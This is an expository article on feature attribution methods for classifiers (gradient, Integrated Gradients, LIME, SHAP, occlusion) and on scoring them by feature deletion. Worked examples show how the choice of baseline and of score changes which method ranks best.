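# Scoring and ranking feature explanation methods, and judging which one helps to improve a classifier

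## Feature explanations and the scores used to compare them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature. The model is usually a classifier, a program fitted to labelled examples that takes a description of a case and returns a score for each possible class. The features are the entries in that description, such as income, age and debt in a loan application, words in a text, or pixels in a photograph. An attribution for one prediction is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\phi_i$ is the contribution the method assigns to feature $i$. In most methods, a positive number means that the feature raised the score, and a negative number means that it lowered the score.

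Dozens of algorithms produce such vectors, and they often produce different ones for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison in which Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. The true contributions are usually unknown, so researchers cannot check which explanation is right. Instead, they score the quality of each explanation, for example by how far the output falls when the features it names are removed, and rank the methods by these scores. It is harder to determine whether the top-ranked method is also the one that helps someone repair a classifier.

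### How the methods produce their numbers

In the formulas below, $f$ is the classifier's score for the class of interest and $x$ is the input.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay put:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). One backward pass gives a value for every pixel, and these values, displayed as an image, form a saliency map. The gradient can be misleading where a network's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for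 the whole output.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the feature value extends a long-standing practice from linear models, where, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, practitioners debug a prediction by looking at the products of coefficients and feature values. A feature with the value zero gets no credit, whatever its gradient. That seems sensible for a word that does not occur in a text, but less so for a black pixel, since black can be informative. Flat regions remain a problem, as the attribution at $x = 2$ in the model above is still zero.

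Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, uses gradients from a whole path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1 - t)\,x' + t\,x\big) \, dt$$

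Here $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat model, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The attributions depend a good deal on the baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (½, ½) and the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1).

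Occlusion needs no gradients at all. It replaces a feature, or a patch $p$ of neighbouring features, with a baseline value and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an analysis in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey patch and plotted the probability of the correct class for each patch position. This method, called occlusion, removes one part of the input at a time, so it misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features and both equal 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero.

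LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes features in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or "super-pixels", patches of adjoining and similar pixels, in an image. The algorithm switches random subsets of the parts off, runs the classifier on each altered input $z$, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the results:

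$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is the pattern of parts switched on and off, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short, for instance by allowing at most $K$ words. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, no linear $g$ will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user.

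SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. Reveal the features one after another, note how much each changes the expected output, and average over every possible order:

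$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the larger-of-two model, with zero standing for an unknown feature, the feature that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives ½. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has all three of these properties: the attributions account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The theorem does not specify how to define $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the known features, but practical versions often assume that features are independent and fill in the unknown ones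 with values from the whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent. The number of subsets in the exact sum doubles with each added feature, so software estimates the sum. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is the LIME regression with no penalty and a particular set of weights.

Grad-CAM, a method for images, works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map in a chosen layer, typically the last convolutional one, and averages it over all positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. The result, enlarged to the size of the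 picture, is a heatmap of regions. The heatmap's values do not add up to the output, so it cannot replace an attribution where the sums matter.

All of these methods are local, meaning that they explain one prediction. Global importance describes how much a feature matters to the model across a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature that matters globally may be irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa. One way to measure global importance is to average local scores, such as absolute SHAP values, over many cases. This works for a table with an "age" column, where the feature means the same thing in every row, but it makes little sense for pixels, because the top left pixel shows something different in every photograph. Global importance can also be defined directly. SAGE, a method related to SHAP, does this by dividing the model's predictive performance, rather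 than a single output, among the features.

### A model with nothing hidden

It is tempting to blame the disagreement between methods on the obscurity of neural networks. A model simple enough to read at a glance suggests otherwise. Let

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

and let there be a third feature, $x_3$, which the model ignores. The input is (1, 5, 9), so the output is 8. The averages of the three features in the data are (0, 4.5, 9). For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to $w_i (x_i - \text{mean}_i)$, which gives 3 × 1 for the first feature and 1 × 0.5 for the second.

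| Method | Stand-in for a removed feature | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 3 | 1 | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | 3 | 5 | 0 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion, or LIME without its penalty | zero | 3 | 5 | 0 | $x_2$ |
| SHAP, independent features | data mean | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion | data mean | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | $x_1$ |

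Every row is computed correctly from a fully known model, yet the methods disagree on which feature ranks first. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in each feature. Gradient times input divides the total of 8 among the features. SHAP divides up the 3.5 by which this output exceeds the output for an average case, and it gives $x_2$ little credit because 5 is close to that feature's usual value. The gradient's ordering also depends on the units. Measuring $x_1$ in units a tenth of the size changes its value to 10 and its coefficient to 0.3, so the gradient becomes (0.3, 1, 0) and ranks $x_2$ first. The other rows don't change.

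The zero attribution for $x_3$ describes the model, and it would be correct even if $x_3$ predicted the label very well in the data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model-centric attribution, which describes the model, from data-centric attribution, which describes the data.

For linear models, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP agree exactly once they share a baseline. For nonlinear models, they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, because it alone determines the output along the path. The Shapley calculation splits the credit into (½, ½). Occlusion, by the formula above, gives (1, 1), which adds up to twice the actual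 change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring the Integrated Gradients answer to the Shapley one was "somewhat subjective".

### What a ranking of methods claims

Gevaert and colleagues define an explanation method as a function that takes a model, an input and a class and returns a vector. A score is a second function, which usually takes the model, the input, the class and that vector and returns one number. A ranking averages these numbers over a set of inputs. So "method A is better than method B" means that A does better than B for a particular model, dataset, score and purpose.

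It is risky to assume that a ranking of explanation methods will hold for a different model, dataset or purpose. Gevaert and colleagues tested many methods on eight image datasets and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did not reliably outperform DeepLIFT, the technique it builds on, even though DeepSHAP has a stronger theoretical basis and DeepLIFT needs less computation. Different scores also appeared to measure different properties of an explanation. Gevaert and colleagues advise running a new benchmark for each use case. This accounts for the model and the data, but whoever chooses the score still has to decide which one suits the purpose.

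In practice, feature explanations have often been used for debugging. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why their models performed poorly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. Feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Machine-learning engineers were the usual readers, and used the explanations to check what a model had learned. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the model's decisions. At one company that analysed video of drivers, a detector for raised cheeks turned out to focus on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when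 they smile.

These interviews are several years old, and many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members were already interested in the subject, so the proportions may not be representative. How the organisations judged their explanations may be more informative. For models of loan repayment, insurance risk and malicious reviews, Bhatt and colleagues list completeness as the criterion. In the linear example, completeness does not distinguish gradient times input from SHAP, because both satisfy it. Gradient times input sums to 8, the difference between the output and the output at zero, while SHAP sums to 3.5, the difference between the output and the output at the data means. Yet an engineer who inspects only the top feature would examine $x_2$ with one method and $x_1$ with the other.

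### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how close they come to the intended use. The scheme covers every kind of explanation and fits feature attributions well.

Automatic proxies are the cheapest way to evaluate explanations because no people take part. A researcher chooses a formal definition of quality, such as a deletion score, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally-grounded evaluation. It can cover many methods and inputs, and it may be the only option while a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Its usefulness depends on the proxy, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated what the proxy measures.

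In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or say what would need to change in the input to change the output. Lay participants can do these tasks, so the experiments are larger and cheaper than those with specialists. Picking the better explanation reveals the least about the model, since people can prefer an explanation that misdescribes it.

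The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real job. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of a diagnostic system, for example, and the engineers Bhatt and colleagues interviewed would find and fix a classifier's faults. The evaluation measures how well people do the job, such as how many errors they identify. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how well people do when given explanations written by other people.

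Doshi-Velez and Kim also insisted that the levels of evaluation be linked, so that a method's performance on an automatic proxy reflects its performance in real use. They considered it an open problem to find which proxies do this for which applications. One approach would be to build a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's result on each task in the cells. Patterns in the table might then show which tasks are similar and which methods to try on a new one. They expected the table to be expensive to build, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

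## Why the true importance of a feature is usually unknown

If we knew how much each feature matters to a classifier, we could score an explanation by comparing it with the true importances. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that these are typically unavailable in the applications where people turn to explanations. Researchers can build an artificial dataset with known importances, but they don't have them for a working credit model. "True importance" also has more than one meaning, and an explanation can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

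### Three kinds of ground truth

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a classifier that might use a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Suppose a hospital with very sick patients stamps its X-rays with such a watermark, so the watermark is correlated with disease in the training data, and the classifier relies on the watermark alone. A shadow on the lung is also correlated with disease, but the classifier ignores it.

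| Feature | Does the model use it? | Does it predict the label in the training data? | Does a radiologist think it relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | yes | yes | no |
| Shadow on the lung | no | yes | yes |

If a classifier relies only on a watermark in the X-rays, a faithful attribution gives all the credit to the watermark. A radiologist will rightly object that this makes no medical sense, and that objection is useful to someone debugging the classifier because it exposes the fault. An explanation method that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray, regardless of what the classifier used, would satisfy the radiologist and hide the problem.

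Sarpong and Commey call agreement with human judgement plausibility, and warn that some common measures do not separate it from faithfulness. One such measure is the overlap between the highlighted pixels and a box a person drew around the object. An explanation can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

Studying the data cannot replace studying the model either. When two features carry the same information, a classifier can predict equally well with either one, so the data do not show which it uses. The data column of the table also varies between hospitals, because the watermark predicts nothing in a hospital that stamps every image.

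An explanation can look wrong because the classifier is faulty or because the explanation is unfaithful, so a debugger needs some reason to trust the explanation before blaming the classifier. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in the second it counted against it. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That is a fair judgement of the model if the explanation in question is faithful, but it gives no reason to believe the first explanation over the second. If the second is the faithful one, a debugger who chooses the first because it looks sensible will miss a fault.

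### When the whole model is known

Even an engineer who can read the model completely may not be able to say how important a feature is. Let

$$f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$$

with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. This is the larger-of-two model again, restricted to zeros and ones, so occlusion gives (0, 0) and the Shapley values are (½, ½). It helps to set this beside $x_1$ AND $x_2$, which returns 1 only if both features are 1.

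| Quantity, for each of the two features | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the feature is removed from the input (occlusion) | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output when the feature alone is added to the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Occlusion measures whether a feature is necessary for the output when the other feature is present. Adding a feature to the baseline measures whether that feature is enough by itself. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two measurements, and here that average is the same for models that behave in opposite ways.

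The choice matters to someone debugging the classifier. Suppose $x_1$ is the watermark, $x_2$ is the shadow on the lung, and the classifier computes their OR. For a patient with both, occlusion gives the watermark no credit, because the shadow alone is enough for a positive diagnosis. But the classifier will also report disease in a healthy patient whose X-ray has the watermark, and adding the watermark to the baseline would reveal this. The Shapley values (½, ½) do flag the watermark, but an engineer who sees only those values cannot tell whether erasing it would change the diagnosis.

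### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau et al. (PNAS, 2024) proved that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

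A model with one feature is enough to see how the proof works. Take the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers the output of $f_B$. Linearity extends the example to models with many features. The gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, distinguishes the two functions, with values of 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$.

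In the general theorem, a user has two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature varies near the input, for instance that it rises or that it falls. The user decides between them by any rule at all, as long as the rule relies only on the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

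$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin also reaches this bound, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either hypothesised behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

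SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on $f_A$ and $f_B$, but their values still don't show which way the output will move. The theorem concerns this problem, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that methods must disagree. Shapley values close to zero also don't generally mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took such values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

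The theorem is about the least favourable model, so explanations might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and computed explanations for 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature over a range around its value to test whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

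The results for images are less damaging than they seem, because each "feature" was a single pixel and people rarely debug a classifier one pixel at a time. The theorem also concerns only small changes around the input, whereas someone debugging a classifier may want to know what happens when the watermark is removed entirely. Occluding the watermark measures this directly if the baseline is the same image without it.

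Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the task first and then querying the model until the question is settled. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, the user must say how far the feature may move ($\delta$) and how large a change in output counts ($\varepsilon$). If the output never changes faster than some rate $L$, then testing $n$ random values of a single feature gives no false alarms and detects a real dependence with probability

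$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may move together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. That is feasible for many classifiers, but someone has to suspect the watermark first. An attribution might still help them decide where to look.

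Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but it can fail for larger ones, so not everyone should go back to gradients. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, if the model may be a polynomial of any degree, its output and gradient at one point are compatible with any labels at other points. The gradient becomes informative if the user can assume that the model's gradients are smooth and bounded. How much an explanation reveals therefore depends on what the user already knows about the model.

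### Each method fits the model in a different place

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why the methods differ in the first place. They showed that eight common methods all approximate the classifier $f$ by a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, over some set of altered inputs:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

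The random quantity $\xi$ alters the input $x$, and the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of $\xi$ defines the neighbourhood of $x$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in that neighbourhood. The attributions are the coefficients of the $g$ that matches $f$ best.

| Method | Altered inputs | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input plus vanishingly small noise | gradients |
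| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input | the input plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | the input scaled by a number between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times input | the input scaled by a number just below 1 | gradients |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | the input with random sets of features switched off, under different weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | the input with one feature at a time switched off | outputs |

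The eighth method is C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of switching features off. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

From this, Han and colleagues derived what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error that the best available simple model makes on any input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. For example, a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere. The theorem is limited because the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, and the bound is zero when the classifier is itself linear.

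Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 predictions, and then disturbed the features that each method had rated unimportant. If an explanation is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern in data on home-equity credit, and also when they disturbed the features rated most important. Which methods rank highest therefore depends largely on how the researcher chooses to disturb the features.

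To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation recovers the coefficients of a linear classifier. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass for continuous features, while the standard forms of the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. For $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 5$ and a third feature that the classifier ignores, the first three methods return (3, 1, 0) and the other five return (3, 5, 0). But (3, 5, 0) correctly divides the output among the features relative to a baseline of zero, so the test favours one meaning of importance without showing that the other is mistaken.

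Switching a feature on and off can miss how the output changes in between. For example, $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ is 0 both at the input $x = 1$ and at the baseline $x = 0$, so occlusion gives the feature a score of 0, even though the slope at the input is $-\pi$.

### How far methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared. The data scientists considered two explanations to disagree when they had different top features, put them in a different order or gave them different signs.

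Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The correlations varied widely around the median that Sarpong and Commey quote. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but these two groups agreed little with each other. One would expect this pattern from the neighbourhoods in Han and colleagues' scheme.

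The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news texts. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, or well beyond the recommended number, so sampling error is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

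In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The study is small, but the appeal to intuition is a concern for debugging because it favours explanations that make a faulty classifier look reasonable.

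*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. This may spare users some confusion, but it also changes the model, and two methods that agree can still leave the same question unanswered, as $f_A$ and $f_B$ show.

### Deciding whether a disagreement is real

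Sarpong and Commey recommend investigating a disagreement before drawing any conclusion from it. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same number, such as the probability of one class, and use the same features, such as words or regions.
2. Compare the baselines and the rules for filling in missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger budget of samples or integration steps.
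4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks turn up no difference that could explain it.

In the linear example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_2$ a value of 5, and SHAP gives it 0.5. Step 2 resolves this conflict, because the two methods agree once both use the data means. None of the steps resolves their conflict over $\min(x_1, x_2)$, because both methods start from zeros and both calculations are exact.

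The protocol removes false alarms, but it can't determine which of two substantively different answers is right. Many comparisons will never reach the fourth step. The gradient, for example, has no baseline to share with Kernel SHAP, and Sarpong and Commey remark that it would be strange if those two agreed.

### Same prediction, different model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method the same and varied the model instead, computing SHAP values for different models that made the same prediction. The study used 24 datasets and five kinds of model, four built from decision trees and one linear (logistic regression). It compared the models in pairs, using only the cases on which all five predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.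 This correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

The differences affected the top-ranked features, which are the ones people look at. In predicting income for 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost, a tree model, typically ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the logistic regression model and might pass the XGBoost model.

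There are several reasons for caution. The models' accuracy differed slightly, averaging 0.792 for logistic regression and 0.818 to 0.827 for the tree models. Thackshanaramana computed exact SHAP values for the trees but sampled ones for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the estimator. On five of the datasets, using LIME instead shrank the gap from 0.261 to 0.078. A control experiment compared XGBoost with itself under different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the control may have compared identical models.

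SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so two models with the same outputs on every possible input would receive the same SHAP values. The models in the study agreed on the predicted class for particular cases, but they could still differ in their scores and in their outputs on the artificial inputs that SHAP constructs. Different attributions can therefore each be faithful to their own model. An engineer who trains and explains a simpler model of similar accuracy may learn nothing about the fault in the classifier in use.

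## Scoring an explanation by removing the features it names

If a classifier relies on a feature, replacing that feature with an uninformative value should change the output. Most automatic scores for explanations use this idea because it requires neither human judges nor known feature importances. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two popular versions, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). The paper also introduced the RISE explanation method, which hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output over the copies where that pixel is visible.

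### From an ordering of features to a score

The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first feature with its baseline value and record the classifier's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until every feature has its baseline value.
4. Plot the output against the number of replaced features and take the area under the curve.

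Let $T_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions, and let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input with the features in $S$ replaced. Up to a constant factor, the area is

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus T_k})$$

A low score is good because it means the output fell early. Software may remove pixels in batches or compute the area slightly differently. The first and last outputs are the same for every ordering, so including them in the sum doesn't change a ranking on one input.

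Insertion runs in the other direction. It starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the features in order of attribution, so a high score is good:

$$\text{Insertion} = \sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus (N \setminus T_k)})$$

Both scores depend only on the order of the attributions. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0.5, 0) always receive the same deletion score, although the second gives the middle feature half the attribution that the first does.

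Faithfulness correlation also takes the sizes into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). The evaluator draws random sets $S$ of a fixed size, replaces the features in each set, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the attributions:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \operatorname{Corr}_S \Big( f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}), \; \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)$$

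The best value is 1. Doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged, so the score measures their proportions, not their overall scale. An image has too many subsets to try them all, and Bhatt and his co-authors warn that a sample of them may give an inaccurate estimate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that the correlation is defined only if both quantities vary from one subset to another. An explanation that gives all features the same attribution therefore has no score.

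Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is the strictest of these scores about the numbers themselves. It subtracts a random vector $\Delta$ from the input and compares the actual drop in output with the drop that the attributions predict:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta} \Big[ \big( \Delta^\top \phi - ( f(x) - f(x - \Delta) ) \big)^2 \Big]$$

A lower infidelity is better. When a feature is removed, its entry in $\Delta$ is the difference between its value and its baseline value. The product $\Delta^\top \phi$ predicts the resulting drop in the model's output by multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature, so it treats attributions as rates per unit of change. A gradient gives such rates, but gradient times input gives total contributions. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient (3, 1, 0) predicts every drop exactly and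 has an infidelity of 0. At the input (1, 5, 9), gradient times input gives (3, 5, 0), which overstates the effect of $x_2$ by 4 per unit. The two methods tie once each gradient-times-input attribution is divided by its feature's value, so an evaluator who skips this conversion will penalise a method for its units.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

The linear example also shows how much the baseline matters. Its data means are (0, 4.5, 9). Gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first, while the gradient ranks $x_1$ first.

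With a baseline of zero, deleting features in the order given by gradient times input produces outputs of 8, 3, 0 and 0, which add up to 11. The gradient's order produces 8, 5, 0 and 0, which add up to 13. A lower sum is better, so gradient times input scores better. With the same model, input and explanations but the data means as the baseline, the sums are 24.5 for gradient times input (8, 7.5, 4.5 and 4.5) and 22 for the gradient (8, 5, 4.5 and 4.5), so the gradient scores better.

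| Score | Baseline | Gradient | Gradient times input | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (low is good) | zero | 13 | 11 | gradient times input |
| Deletion | data mean | 22 | 24.5 | gradient |
| Insertion (high is good) | zero | 19 | 21 | gradient times input |
| Insertion | data mean | 28 | 25.5 | gradient |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | zero | 0.43 | 1.00 | gradient times input |
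| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | data mean | 0.98 | 0.27 | gradient |

It is easy to see why. In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and baseline values $b_i$, replacing feature $i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i \, (x_i - b_i)$$

regardless of which features have already gone. A feature that goes early stays out for more steps, so the lowest possible deletion score comes from sorting by this quantity, largest first. Occlusion with the same baseline computes exactly this quantity and therefore cannot lose. In other words, the score favours whichever method shares its baseline.

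For each baseline in the table, the insertion score adds no evidence beyond the deletion score. With a linear model, the deletion and insertion outputs at each step add up to the model's output at the input plus its output at the baseline. The two scores therefore sum to 32 with the zero baseline and to 50 with the mean baseline, whatever the order of the features.

Both baselines are legitimate, since they test different things. But it is misleading to use zeros because they are the software's default and then present the top-scoring method as the most faithful. Infidelity has a similar weakness, since *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods minimise it, each for its own kind of perturbation.

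### Eleven baselines on an image classifier

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how far this problem extends to real networks. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images, using ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They repeated this with 11 baselines. Some filled the removed pixels with random noise or a single colour, such as black or the average colour of the dataset. Others shuffled pixels or scrambled the image's spatial frequencies.

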